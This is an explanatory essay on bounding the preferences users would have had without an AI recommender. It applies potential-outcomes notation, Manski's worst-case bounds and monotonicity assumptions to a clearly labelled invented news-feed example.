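# Bounding the preferences a user would have had without an AI system

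## Preferences with and without the system

AI systems now choose much of what people read, watch and buy, and what people see has some effect on what they come to want. A news feed that favours opinion pieces, for example, may increase its readers' taste for them. Measuring a system's effect on its users' preferences requires comparing those preferences with the ones they would have had without the system, which nobody can observe. Statisticians and economists face the same problem when they study school programmes and medical treatments. Partial identification, a branch of their work, uses the available data to bound a quantity that the data cannot determine exactly. Applied to preferences, it gives a range for what people would have wanted without the system and shows which assumptions narrow that range.

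Much AI research avoids the question by treating preferences as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object that alignment methods (methods for making AI systems act as people want) usually model a person with a single, unchanging reward function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) still finds this assumption, both in systems that adopt one set of values as a fixed target and in personal assistants that aim at whatever preferences they currently infer for a user.

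There is some field evidence that feeds change people's political opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly gave active US users of X an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted political opinion towards more conservative positions. Earlier research found no political effects from switching off the algorithm on Meta's platforms, so the effect seems to vary between systems.

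### Before and after

A preference trajectory is the sequence of a person's preferences over time. For example, a reader might prefer plain reporting to commentary when she joins a personalised news feed in January, but prefer commentary by July. The feed may have caused this change, but an election during those months, or a new job with colleagues who argue about columnists, could also explain it.

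Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out what a before-and-after comparison has to assume. One condition is temporal stability: the response without the cause would be the same whenever one measured it. Another is causal transience, which means that the earlier spell without the cause, and the act of measuring, leave no trace on the later response. Both are usually safe for a light switch. Even there, Holland remarks, anyone who had just watched the light going on and off for no apparent reason would doubt what a flick of the switch proved. For the reader of the feed, temporal stability means that her taste without the feed would have been the same in July as in January, which is exactly the thing in doubt. (Causal transience is shaky too, since a January questionnaire about news habits might set her thinking about them.)

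The trajectory she would have followed without the feed is her no-system baseline. The induced shift is her observed preference minus the no-system baseline at the same date. With these two terms the before-and-after change splits into parts:

July preference − January preference = (July preference − July baseline) + (July baseline − January preference)

The first bracket is the induced shift, and the second is drift, the change that would have happened without the system. Either can be positive, negative or zero, so their sum can overstate or understate the induced shift. Suppose a reader likes commentary in January and still likes it in July. Her preference hasn't changed, but if she would have tired of commentary without the feed, the feed has shifted her preference.

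This literature is weak on how much preferences drift without a system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) built an estimator for induced shifts in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They write that people routinely change their preferences "naturally", but do not measure this. In their simulation, users drift even when the recommendations are random, and they drift in the opposite direction to the trained recommenders' push. A before-and-after comparison of those simulated users would therefore understate the push.

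### Two potential outcomes, one observation

Y denotes a person's preference at a given date, with Y = 1 if they prefer commentary and Y = 0 if they prefer plain reporting. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the system and Y(0) without it. For a user of the system, Y(0) is the no-system baseline at that date, and the induced shift is Y(1) − Y(0). Imbens and Rubin (2010) explain in *Causal Inference* that these outcomes are called "potential" because only one is ever realised, the one corresponding to the action actually taken. We therefore can't observe both outcomes for the same person, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

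He also insists that a cause has an effect only relative to another cause. Y(0) therefore has no definite value until someone specifies what the user would have had instead of the system. In the experiment on X, the alternative was a chronological feed, which is very different from not using X at all, and the choice of alternative can change the answer.

Companies that run recommender systems already ask about Y(0), but for behaviour rather than preferences. Screen space for recommendations is limited, and recommending an item to a user who would have streamed it anyway wastes that space. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) treats what the user would have done without the recommendation as the fundamental challenge of causal inference in this field. It points out that many companies already withhold recommendations from a small random fraction of users but rarely use the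 results to build causal models.

### Influence as a difference between distributions

Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, give the comparison a formal shape. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a changing world and collects reward, and they let the reward function itself change. The pieces are these:

- θ is the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens: preferences, but also beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ.
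- s is the state of the outside world and a is the action the system takes.
- T gives the probability of each next pair of s and θ, given the current pair and the action. The system's actions reach the person's preferences through T, and so does everything else that moves them.
- π is a policy, the rule by which the system picks its actions. The inaction policy, π_noop, always picks "do nothing".
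- ξ^θ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}) is a reward trajectory over H steps, the model's counterpart of a preference trajectory.

When the system follows a policy π, the reward trajectory ξ^θ has the distribution P(ξ^θ | π). The *natural reward evolution* is P(ξ^θ | π_noop), the distribution when the system takes no action. A policy π influences the reward if its distribution differs from the natural reward evolution, so that P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

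In their toy example, a system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. If Bob starts in his natural state, he stays there under inaction but leaves it after one step under a policy of constant exposure, so that policy influences the reward. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, constant exposure keeps him one, and a before-and-after comparison shows no change. But under inaction he would have returned to his natural state, so the distributions under exposure and inaction differ, and the definition correctly counts the exposure policy as an influence.

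Under this definition, a system can influence the reward regardless of the size or direction of the change, or whether anyone is to blame for it. A tutoring program that leads a pupil to enjoy algebra influences the reward, just as the conspiracy feed does. Carroll and colleagues accept that in education or therapy, such influence may be the system's whole purpose.

It also doesn't identify which readers changed. If all readers start out preferring plain reporting, and half end up preferring commentary both with the feed and without it, the distribution of trajectories is the same in both conditions, so by this test the feed has no influence. But the feed may still have changed which readers end up preferring commentary. In that case, many readers have an induced shift of +1 or −1, and the shifts cancel out.

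A larger difference between the model and any real feed is that Carroll and colleagues assume T is known. They also assume that "do nothing" is a meaningful action, which they concede is hard to define in practice. Given T, the natural reward evolution can be calculated. But nobody knows T for real readers, and records of people using a feed show trajectories under π, never under π_noop.

### A news feed with invented figures

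The calculations from here on use one invented example, with figures chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Sixty per cent of a population use a personalised news feed. D is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user. After six months, 70% of users and 40% of non-users prefer commentary to plain reporting. So out of every 100 people, 60 are users, of whom 42 prefer commentary, and 40 are non-users, of whom 16 do. These are exact population shares, so they have no sampling error.

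How many of the 60 users would have preferred commentary without the feed?

The difference of 30 percentage points between users and non-users equals the average induced shift only if 40% of the users, or 24 of the 60, would have preferred commentary without the feed, the same share as among non-users. Holland calls a raw difference of this kind the *prima facie* causal effect and warns that it need not equal the real one. The 30 points are the sum of the average induced shift among users and the gap that would have existed between users and non-users even without the feed. There may well be such a gap, since people who enjoy commentary have more reason to sign up for a feed full of it. If 55% of the users would have preferred commentary anyway, the feed accounts for 15 points and self-selection for the other 15. The stipulated figures are equally consistent with this split and with the feed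 accounting for all 30 points.

### Three things one might want to know

*The average baseline of users* is E[Y(0) | D = 1], the average of Y(0) among users only. Because Y is either 0 or 1, this is the share of users who would have preferred commentary without the feed. Subtracting it from 70% gives the average induced shift among users. Holland separates averages over the exposed from averages over everyone, and the two are easy to confuse. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, bounds the average effect over a whole population, which also depends on how non-users would have responded to the feed. Measuring what the feed did to its users doesn't require that information.

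The average baseline does not determine the share of users whom the feed shifted, because shifts in opposite directions cancel. If the average baseline were known to be 50%, for example, both of the cases below would fit.

| Kind of user | Y(1) | Y(0) | Induced shift | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers commentary with or without the feed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 35% |
| Prefers commentary only with the feed | 1 | 0 | +1 | 20% | 35% |
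| Prefers commentary only without the feed | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0% | 15% |
| Prefers plain reporting with or without the feed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 15% |

In both cases, 70% of users prefer commentary when they have the feed and 50% would prefer it without the feed, so the average induced shift is 20 points. But the feed changed the preferences of a fifth of users in case A and half of users in case B.

*One user's own path.* A complaint about manipulation often comes from a particular person, who wants to know what she would have preferred without the system. Holland warns that if effects vary a lot from person to person, an average may be irrelevant to her case, however carefully one estimates it. An average does carry over to individuals if the effect is the same for everyone, but that assumption is very unlikely to hold for a yes-or-no preference. Each person's shift can only be −1, 0 or +1,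 so an average shift of 20 points cannot be anyone's own shift. Her path also includes all the dates between January and July, and two baselines that agree in July may have differed in March.

### What it means to identify a quantity

Even a large amount of data may not be enough to answer these questions. Molinari explains why with a survey problem that the economist Charles Manski analysed in 1989. Researchers interview a sample of homeless people and want to know how many have a home six months later, but by then they can find only some of them. In a made-up example, they find 80% of the sample, and half of those people have a home, which is 40% of the original sample. Anywhere from none to all of the missing 20% might have homes, so the true share is between 40% and 60%.

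A quantity is point-identified if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, fix it at a single value. Assuming that the missing people fare just like the ones the researchers found would point-identify the share at 50%. Nothing in the survey could refute that assumption, but people with a new home could plausibly be easier or harder to find. Without the assumption, the share is partially identified, which means that unlimited data and the remaining assumptions confine it to a set of values but not to a single one. The identified set (Molinari's term is "sharp identification region") contains all the values consistent with the data and the assumptions, here 40% to 60%. Its end points are sharp bounds, the narrowest that the data and assumptions justify. "Between 30% and 70%" would also be true, but less informative. Molinari notes that such loose sets are often easier to calculate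 and sometimes good enough, for example when the only question is whether a policy does harm on average.

If the researchers interviewed ten times as many people at the same rate of loss, their estimates of the 80% and the one half would become more precise, but the 20-point gap would stay as wide. Finding more of the missing people would narrow it.

The unobserved potential outcome is a missing answer of the same sort, and Molinari treats it as one. At the 95% confidence level, a survey of 1,000 news feed users would have a margin of error of about three percentage points around the 70%, and a survey of 100,000 would have one of about 0.3 points, but neither would record Y(0) for any user. Molinari recommends first working out what the data imply with no assumptions about the missing outcomes, then adding assumptions and reporting how much each one shrinks the set.

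## Why data do not fix the baseline, and the bounds they give without further assumptions

### Two worlds with the same figures

Comparing two imaginary worlds shows how little the data alone determine about the baseline. In both, researchers find exactly the figures assumed for the news feed.

In the drift world, the users were moving towards commentary anyway, perhaps because an election was coming. The 42 users who prefer commentary would also prefer it without the feed, and the feed has changed nobody's preference. In the influence world, only 24 of the 60 users would prefer commentary without the feed, and the feed has led the other 18 of the 42 to prefer it.

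| | Drift world | Influence world |
|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer commentary (observed) | 42 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Non-users who prefer commentary (observed) | 16 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Users who would prefer commentary without the feed (never observed) | 42 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Average induced shift among users | 0 | +30 points |

A questionnaire in January, before anyone had the feed, wouldn't distinguish the two worlds. Users can start from the same share in both, with something other than the feed moving them by July in the drift world. Interviewing more people wouldn't help either. Every possible set of answers is equally probable in both worlds, so someone who starts out thinking the drift world is twice as likely as the influence world should still think so after a million interviews.

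The economist Tjalling Koopmans formally separated identification problems from sampling error in 1949. Manski (2026) points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that only better data can reduce an identification problem. Here, such data would have to cover some of these users, or people known to resemble them, living without the feed.

### What keeps the baseline unknown

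The most basic problem is that Y(0) is missing for every user of the feed. In the survey of homeless people, by contrast, the researchers lost a fifth of their sample and could still use the data from the other four fifths.

The same gap arises in off-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of a new recommendation policy from the logs of an old one. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) splits that value into two parts. The logs identify the part that comes from situations in which the old policy sometimes took the action the new one would take. They contain no outcomes for the other part, which comes from situations in which the old policy never took that action. If the new policy is "no feed" and the logs cover only people who had the feed throughout, the logs identify none of its value.

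Filling in the users' missing answers from the non-users assumes that we live in the influence world. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", meaning that whether an outcome is missing is statistically independent of its value. Manski thinks it is rarely credible for data that researchers gather by passive observation, and it is especially doubtful here because people choose whether to use the AI system.

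Researchers can relax the assumption by comparing users with non-users who were similar before the feed existed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 45 of the 60 users and 10 of the 40 non-users read the news every day before the feed existed. Among the non-users, 7 of the 10 daily readers prefer commentary, as do 9 of the other 30. If users without the feed would have preferred commentary at the same rate as non-users with the same reading habit, 36 of the 60 would have preferred it (45 × 0.7 + 15 × 0.3). The estimated baseline then rises from 40% to 60%, and the estimated shift falls from 30 percentage points to 10.

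One question about reading habits produced that large correction, and a further question might produce another. Such corrections assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, users and non-users would have had the same average outcome under the same condition. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a statistics textbook, calls this assumption ignorability. The figures cannot confirm it. A daily reader who signed up for the feed may well differ from a daily reader who looked at it and declined.

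Tastes also affect how people use the feed, and their use affects their later tastes. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe the user and the system as two coupled dynamical systems, each of which takes the other's output as its input. A user's internal state x changes according to a rule

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t),

where u_t is what the system shows at time t and w_t stands for outside disturbances. The new state affects what the user does, and what the user does affects what the system shows next. In their toy example, a viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the last video. Watch time is attention multiplied by quality, and the recommender learns from the watch time.

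Now take a reader who opens a few opinion pieces in February and finds more of them in her feed in March. By April she is reading little else. Perhaps her appetite was growing for outside reasons, through w_t, and the feed merely kept up with it. Or perhaps the extra pieces, u_t, created the appetite. Either way the log contains a rising share of commentary on the screen and a rising share among the articles she opens. (Whether opening an article shows a preference at all is a separate difficulty, for a later section.)

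This loop also spoils the comparison of heavy users with light ones. If researchers ignore what the readers preferred in March, self-selection biases the comparison, because the heavy users will include many who already liked commentary. But if they adjust for this by comparing only readers with the same taste in March, they leave out any effect the feed had on that taste before March.

A recommender that predicts its users well may still lack good information about what they would have liked without it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models an algorithm that treats tastes as fixed while its own recommendations change them. Under certain conditions, the algorithm learns its users' preferences even though this assumption is wrong. Accurate predictions of what users like now are therefore compatible with either a large shift caused by the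 recommender or no shift at all.

In the same model, long-run preferences depend on how much the algorithm repeats what has worked and how much it tries items whose appeal is uncertain. More repetition can polarise users. Lankireddy and colleagues can trace this influence because they specified the rule by which preferences change. For real readers the rule f is unknown, and estimating it from logs involves the same ambiguity as in the February reader example.

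Finally, records often begin too late, because a company may not ask users about their tastes until they have been using the feed for a while. If the first survey comes three months in, when 60% of users prefer commentary (another stipulated figure), then the rise to 70% by month six leaves out any effect the feed had in the first three months. An analyst may also mistake the 60% for the users' original taste, when the feed has already influenced it.

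### What random assignment removes

Suppose researchers randomly assign people who sign up for the feed to get it or not, before anyone has used it. In the ideal case, everyone keeps to the assigned condition and answers the final questionnaire. Manski regards this as perhaps the only situation in which scientists agree that "missing at random" is highly credible. The average among people assigned to go without the feed then gives the average baseline of those who got it.

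The coin toss removes self-selection from this comparison, because tastes no longer determine who has the feed. Drift remains, but it affects both groups alike and cancels out in the difference. Taste and use still influence each other in the group with the feed, but this doesn't bias the comparison, because any such influence after the coin toss is part of the feed's effect. It would bias a comparison of heavy and light users within that group, because the coin toss didn't determine how much each person read.

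Random assignment solves the problem of late records only if it happens before exposure. Participants in the experiment on X were already active users, so the experiment could not show what they would have thought had they never joined.

Even an ideal experiment gives only the average Y(0), not the Y(0) of each person who gets the feed. The calculation also assumes that one person's feed doesn't affect another person's tastes, an assumption discussed in a later section. If some of the people without the feed never answer the final questionnaire, the average is again only partly known, as in the survey of homeless people.

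### Worst-case bounds

Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, derived worst-case bounds that apply without random assignment and assume nothing about the missing outcomes except their minimum and maximum. For a yes-or-no preference, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1.

Let b be the average baseline among users, E[Y(0) | D = 1]. Because b is a share, it lies in [0, 1], and the data do not narrow that range. The average induced shift among users is 0.70 − b. If every user would have preferred commentary even without the feed, the shift is 0.70 − 1 = −0.30, and if none would have, it is 0.70. The bounds on the shift are therefore [−0.30, 0.70].

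The baseline of the whole population includes people whose Y(0) is on record. The law of total probability splits it into a part for non-users and a part for users:

E[Y(0)] = E[Y(0) | D = 0] · P(D = 0) + E[Y(0) | D = 1] · P(D = 1)

With the stipulated figures this is 0.40 × 0.40 + b × 0.60, or 0.16 + 0.60b. Setting b to 0 and then to 1 gives bounds of [0.16, 0.76]. The width is 0.60, the share of the population whose Y(0) is missing.

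The average with the feed works in the same way, except that now the non-users' answers are missing. Write c for the share of non-users who would prefer commentary if they had the feed. Then

E[Y(1)] = 0.70 × 0.60 + c × 0.40 = 0.42 + 0.40c,

which lies in [0.42, 0.82]. The average effect over the whole population is the difference between the two averages:

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = 0.26 + 0.40c − 0.60b

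It ranges from −0.34, when c = 0 and b = 1, to 0.66, when c = 1 and b = 0.

These bounds are sharp. For any b and c between 0 and 1, some set of potential outcomes reproduces the observed figures exactly, as the drift world does for b = 0.70 and the influence world for b = 0.40. In a world with b = 1, all 60 users would have preferred commentary without the feed, and the feed turned 18 of them towards plain reporting. This seems unlikely for a feed full of opinion pieces, though readers could tire of them. Excluding that world requires an assumption about how people react to feeds.

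Manski calls a quantity partially identified only if the data exclude some of its logically possible values. The users' shift meets this condition because the data narrow its possible range from −1 to 1 down to −0.30 to 0.70. Their baseline does not, because the data exclude none of its possible values.

Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, had to decide which missing outcomes to treat this way. They wanted to know how good the reviews at two computer science venues would have been under other rules for matching reviewers to papers. The larger venue, the 2022 AAAI conference, had 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers. Some pairs that the alternative rules would have produced could not have occurred under the rule in force, so there were no data on how well those reviewers would have judged those papers. The researchers filled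 in the lowest and then the highest value that their assumptions allowed for these pairs.

They did the same for reviewers who had completed only some of their reviews, since a reviewer may skip the papers that suit them badly. For reviewers who had submitted none, they filled in the average of the observed reviews, reasoning that these people were probably just busy. A study of the feed would face similar choices. A user who ignores every questionnaire may be busy, but it is harder to treat answers as missing at random when a user skips only the questions about politics.

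### Why the width is one and the sign stays open

The bounds on the average effect run from −0.34 to 0.66, and those for users run from −0.30 to 0.70, so both intervals are exactly 1 wide. They would be just as wide with other figures, as the table shows by sorting 100 people by what is recorded about them. For non-users, the shift in this table is the one the feed would cause if they had it.

| Group | People | On record | Lowest possible shift | Highest possible shift |
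|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer commentary | 42 | Y(1) = 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Users who prefer plain reporting | 18 | Y(1) = 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Non-users who prefer commentary | 16 | Y(0) = 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Non-users who prefer plain reporting | 24 | Y(0) = 0 | 0 | +1 |

Each person has one known outcome and one unknown outcome, which can be 0 or 1. Each person's shift therefore has two possible values that differ by 1, so the range for any group's average shift has a width of exactly 1. The lower bound is −0.34, which occurs if all 18 + 16 people who could have a shift of −1 do have it. The upper bound is 0.66, which occurs if all 42 + 24 people who could have a shift of +1 do have it.

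Without any data, we know only that the average effect lies between −1 and 1. Observing one outcome per person halves the width of that range, whatever the outcomes are.

The table also shows why these bounds never determine the sign of the average effect. Every person in it could have a shift of zero, so any data are consistent with the feed changing nobody's preference, and the bounds always include zero. In the most extreme case, where every user prefers commentary and no non-user does, the bounds on the average effect are [0, 1]. These bounds rule out a negative average, but the feed might still have no effect and simply attract everyone who likes commentary.

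The bounds are wider when preferences are measured on a longer scale. If people rate their taste for commentary from 1 to 7, the bounds on the average effect are six points wide. If researchers measure it in minutes of reading per day, the only certain maximum is the length of the day, so the bounds are too wide to be useful in practice. If the outcome has neither a minimum nor a maximum, this method gives no bounds on the average effect.

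### Bounds at every date

The same calculation applies at each date in a preference trajectory. If p_t is the share of users who prefer commentary at date t, the average induced shift at that date lies in [p_t − 1, p_t]. After three months, p_t is 60%, so the bounds are [−0.40, 0.60]. After six months, p_t is 70%, so the bounds are [−0.30, 0.70].

Both bounds have risen by ten points because the observed share has. This does not show that the feed's influence grew, though it would look that way on a chart, because the baseline may also have risen or fallen. The change in the shift between the two dates is 0.10 minus the change in the baseline. The baseline could have gone from 0 to 1 in those three months, or from 1 to 0, so the change in the shift could be anything from −0.90 to 1.10. This range has a width of 2, compared with 1 for the shift at a single date, so the data constrain the growth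 of the feed's influence even less than its size.

In January, before anyone has used the feed, the observed preference and the baseline are the same, so if researchers measured the preference then, the upper and lower bounds are equal. By the first date after exposure, the bounds are already a full point apart, because they place no limit on how fast preferences can change. With six monthly dates and a yes-or-no preference, a single reader has 2⁶ = 64 possible baseline trajectories, including one that flips every month. The worst-case approach keeps all 64. Most people would immediately reject several of them, but doing so requires an assumption about how fast preferences drift.

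Who counts as unexposed also depends on the date. Someone who tried the feed in February and quit in March may still be influenced by it in July, so her taste in July may differ from her Y(0). For baseline bounds at date t, D should therefore equal 1 for anyone who has used the feed at any time up to t.

The bounds on the population baseline therefore widen as more people try the feed. They are 0.20 wide when 20% of the population has tried it, 0.60 wide at the stipulated 60%, and 0.95 wide at 95%. A researcher who waits until nearly everyone has used a system will have almost no data on preferences without it, however much data there is on users.

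### Adding sampling error

So far, the 70% has been an exact population share. With a sample, it is an estimate, so the ends of the bounds are estimates too, and a confidence interval has to allow for error in them as well as for the gap between them. Khan and colleagues point out that a method Guido Imbens and Charles Manski published in 2004 does this for worst-case bounds.

Suppose the 70% comes from a random sample of 1,000 users. Its standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000, or about 0.0145. Both ends of [−0.30, 0.70] have the same standard error because each differs from the estimated share only by a constant. To contain the whole identified set in 95% of samples, an interval must extend 1.96 standard errors beyond each end, which gives [−0.328, 0.728].

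Imbens and Manski set a slightly weaker requirement, that the interval contain the true shift in at least 95% of samples, wherever in the identified set it lies. If the true shift is at the bottom of the set, −0.30, the interval can realistically miss it only when the estimated lower end is too high, because the upper end is a whole point away. Only one kind of error matters, so 1.645 standard errors are enough, and the interval shrinks to [−0.324, 0.724].

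With narrow bounds this shortcut fails, because the true value is then close to both ends and can fall outside either. Imbens and Manski therefore let the multiplier c depend on the width. It solves

Φ(c + w/s) − Φ(−c) = 0.95,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, w is the estimated width of the bounds and s is the larger of the standard errors of the two ends. When w is many times s, as it is here, c is 1.645. When w is zero, the bounds have collapsed to a point and c is the usual 1.96.

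For the feed, sampling error accounts for only a small part of the interval's width. Increasing the sample from 100 users to 100,000 narrows the interval only from about [−0.375, 0.775] to [−0.302, 0.702].

### Are bounds this wide any use?

Statisticians have long doubted that such bounds are useful. William Cochran explored worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers in the 1950s but, according to Manski, later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. The textbook describes bounds on an average effect as uninteresting in practice because they often include zero. In fact, bounds with no further assumptions always include zero.

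The complaint also has a commercial version. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2018) recalls presenting early results at a 1988 conference, where the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected that a client wants one number and has no use for a range.

Manski's main reply is what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, the principle that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. Researchers can get a single number for the feed's influence only by assuming a single number for the baseline. Anyone who reports that the feed raised the taste for commentary by 30 points has assumed that b is 0.40, and a company that reports no effect has assumed that b is 0.70. On this view, the width of the bounds reflects how much the evidence leaves unknown, so a method that hides the width doesn't improve the evidence.

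He also examines the reasons people give for wanting one number anyway. He finds little support for the claim that the public in general cannot cope with uncertainty, since people differ a great deal in how they handle it. He accepts the argument that a single number makes decisions simpler, but adds that the decisions may be worse if the number is wrong. He would like the Congressional Budget Office, which predicts how bills will affect the US federal deficit, to publish a low and a high figure for each bill.

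The reply succeeds against the idea that researchers should report a point because a range is awkward. It also undersells the bounds a little, because there are cases in which they exclude something important. If only 5% of a system's users hold some extreme opinion, the system cannot have raised that share by more than five points at that date, no matter who chose to use it or how their tastes were drifting. For an accusation of mass radicalisation among those users, that could be decisive. (The same bounds would allow that the system had lowered the share by 95 points, which few people would be arguing about.)

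The critics are right, though, that the bounds cannot answer the question most people would ask about the feed, which is whether it moved its users towards commentary, moved them away from it, or had no effect. Manski advises those who must decide regardless to use a rule such as minimax regret, which picks the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose an editor must decide whether to offer the same feed to a similar group, and wants as few of them as possible to end up preferring commentary. She loses 70 points if she offers it and b is really 0, but only 30 if she withholds it and b is really 1, so under this rule she should withhold it.

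The two possible losses are the ends of the bounds, p and 1 − p, so the rule depends only on whether more than half of the users prefer commentary. The editor would withhold the feed both in the influence world and in the drift world, where it does nothing. The rule seems to need no dubious assumption, and it protects her against the larger possible loss, but she learns nothing about the feed from it.

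The law of decreasing credibility ranks two assumptions only when one is a stronger version of the other, as "tastes do not drift at all" is of "tastes drift by at most ten points". It can't rank a limit on drift against, say, the claim that the feed never makes anyone like commentary less. Manski accepts that his principle doesn't provide a way to judge credibility. Researchers have to argue for each assumption from what they know about readers and feeds.

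He treats the worst case only as a starting point, however. The textbook criticises the approach but calls it powerful when combined with other qualitative assumptions, and the peer-review study supports this. Saveski and colleagues assumed in one analysis that a better match between reviewer and paper never makes the review worse, and in another that similar matches produce reviews of similar quality. Each assumption narrowed their bounds significantly, and a conference organiser could understand both well enough to dispute them.

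## Assuming a direction of influence or of self-selection

Both ends of the users' worst-case bounds, [−0.30, 0.70], seem unlikely. At the lower end, the feed has put people off commentary, and at the upper end, none of the people who chose to sign up would have liked commentary without the feed. We need an assumption about how the feed affects people to rule out the lower end, and one about who signs up to rule out the upper end.

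### If the feed never puts anyone off commentary

Monotone treatment response is the assumption that the system moves no one's preference in the direction opposite to the one stated. If the stated direction is towards commentary, this means

Y_i(1) ≥ Y_i(0) for every person i.

Manski derived bounds from this assumption in *Monotone Treatment Response* (1997), without assuming anything about who gets the treatment or how one person's response relates to another's.

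The assumption rules out the feed having moved any user away from commentary, so the 18 users who prefer plain reporting would also have preferred it without the feed. At most the other 42 would have preferred commentary anyway, so the baseline b is at most 0.70 and the average induced shift among users lies in [0, 0.70]. The upper end is unchanged because the feed could still be responsible for all 42 users' preference for commentary.

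Under monotone treatment response, the lower end would be zero whatever the data, as Jiang, Chiba and VanderWeele (2014) point out in *Monotone Confounding, Monotone Treatment Selection and Monotone Treatment Response*. The sign therefore comes entirely from the assumption, and an analyst who makes it and then reports that the feed did not reduce its users' taste for commentary has only repeated it. A colleague who assumes the opposite, that the feed never makes anyone like commentary more, gets [−0.30, 0] from the same figures. No survey of users and non-users could show which of them is right, because a feed that changes nobody's preference satisfies both assumptions and fits any figures.

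So the assumption has to be justified in some other way. In *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, Manski and Pepper (2008) think that economic theory often provides a justification. It suggests, for example, that people don't buy more of a product because its price has gone up, and that extra schooling doesn't lower a worker's wage. It is hard to think of a comparable theory for news feeds.

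### If users liked commentary more to begin with

Instead of assuming that users and non-users would have had the same average taste without the feed, researchers can assume an inequality. Monotone treatment selection, which Manski and Pepper introduced in 2000, is the assumption that people who choose the system would, under either condition, average at least as high on the outcome as those who do not:

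E[Y(t) | D = 1] ≥ E[Y(t) | D = 0] for t = 0 and t = 1.

This compares group averages, so individual users can have any taste at all. It also makes no claim about what the feed does. Since 40% of non-users prefer commentary, the users' baseline must be at least 40%, and their average shift is at most 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. The bounds are [−0.30, 0.30]. (Only the t = 0 half matters here. The t = 1 half limits how non-users would respond to the feed, which affects the average over the whole population.)

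One way to argue for this assumption is to name the trait behind the self-selection. Epidemiologists often reason like this. The resulting assumption, which Jiang and colleagues call monotone confounding, is that a single unrecorded trait accounts for the self-selection and pushes treatment and outcome in the same direction. They prove that when there are only two treatment conditions, such as feed and no feed, and a mild technical assumption holds, this is equivalent to monotone treatment selection among people with the same recorded characteristics. Their example is a study of whether a standard treatment for prostate cancer leads to fractures. The records left out the doctors' impressions of how mobile each patient was, and mobile patients were probably more likely to get the treatment and less likely to break a bone.

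For the feed, the trait might be a liking for argument. But people may also sign up because they are short of time and want brief, plain reports. If such people dominate, self-selection is reversed and the users' baseline is at most 40%. The raw gap of 30 points is then a minimum instead of a maximum, and the shift lies in [0.30, 0.70]. Jiang and colleagues combine reversed selection with monotone treatment response to derive bounds whose lower end can be above zero. In this example, reversed selection alone is enough to show that the shift is positive. An analyst therefore needs to know why people signed up before calling the 30 points a maximum.

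Researchers can also apply monotone treatment selection within groups. In the earlier figures on reading habits, 60% of non-users prefer commentary once they are weighted to match the users' mix of habits. If users with each habit would have preferred commentary without the feed at least as often as non-users with that habit, the users' baseline is at least 60% and the maximum shift drops from 30 points to 10. This assumption could fail if many daily readers declined the feed because they already had favourite columnists.

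### Both assumptions together

Under both assumptions, the users' baseline lies between 0.40 and 0.70, and their average shift lies between 0 and 0.30. The influence world and the drift world are now the two ends of the identified set. The raw gap between users and non-users, which was unreliable as an estimate of the feed's effect, is now an upper bound on that effect.

| Assumption | Users' baseline | Users' average shift |
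|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 1] | [−0.30, 0.70] |
| Monotone treatment response | [0, 0.70] | [0, 0.70] |
| Monotone treatment selection | [0.40, 1] | [−0.30, 0.30] |
| Both | [0.40, 0.70] | [0, 0.30] |
| Both, with selection applied within each reading habit | [0.60, 0.70] | [0, 0.10] |

Unlike the worst-case method, the combination works even for outcomes without a known maximum. In a made-up example where users want 25 minutes of commentary a day and non-users want 15, the average shift among users is between 0 and 10 minutes.

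Data can refute the pair, because together they imply that users like commentary at least as much as non-users:

E[Y | D = 1] ≥ E[Y(0) | D = 1] ≥ E[Y | D = 0].

Monotone treatment response implies the left-hand inequality, and monotone treatment selection implies the right-hand one. If a survey found that users liked commentary less than non-users did, at least one of the assumptions would be false, but the survey wouldn't show which. For a yes-or-no preference and a single feed, no such survey can refute either assumption taken alone.

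Passing this test only weakly supports the two assumptions. In *The identification power of smoothness assumptions in models with counterfactual outcomes*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) found that average earnings and employment rose with the number of weeks of training in Job Corps, a US training programme for young people. They took this as a sign that the assumptions were plausible. But averages would also rise if training harmed some people and helped others more.

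### Monotone instrumental variables

Monotone treatment selection is a special case of a broader assumption. A monotone instrumental variable is a recorded characteristic v such that people with higher values of v would, under either condition, average at least as high on the outcome:

E[Y(t) | v = u₂] ≥ E[Y(t) | v = u₁] whenever u₂ ≥ u₁.

Monotone treatment selection uses D itself as v. An ordinary instrument, which a later section covers, requires the averages to be equal.

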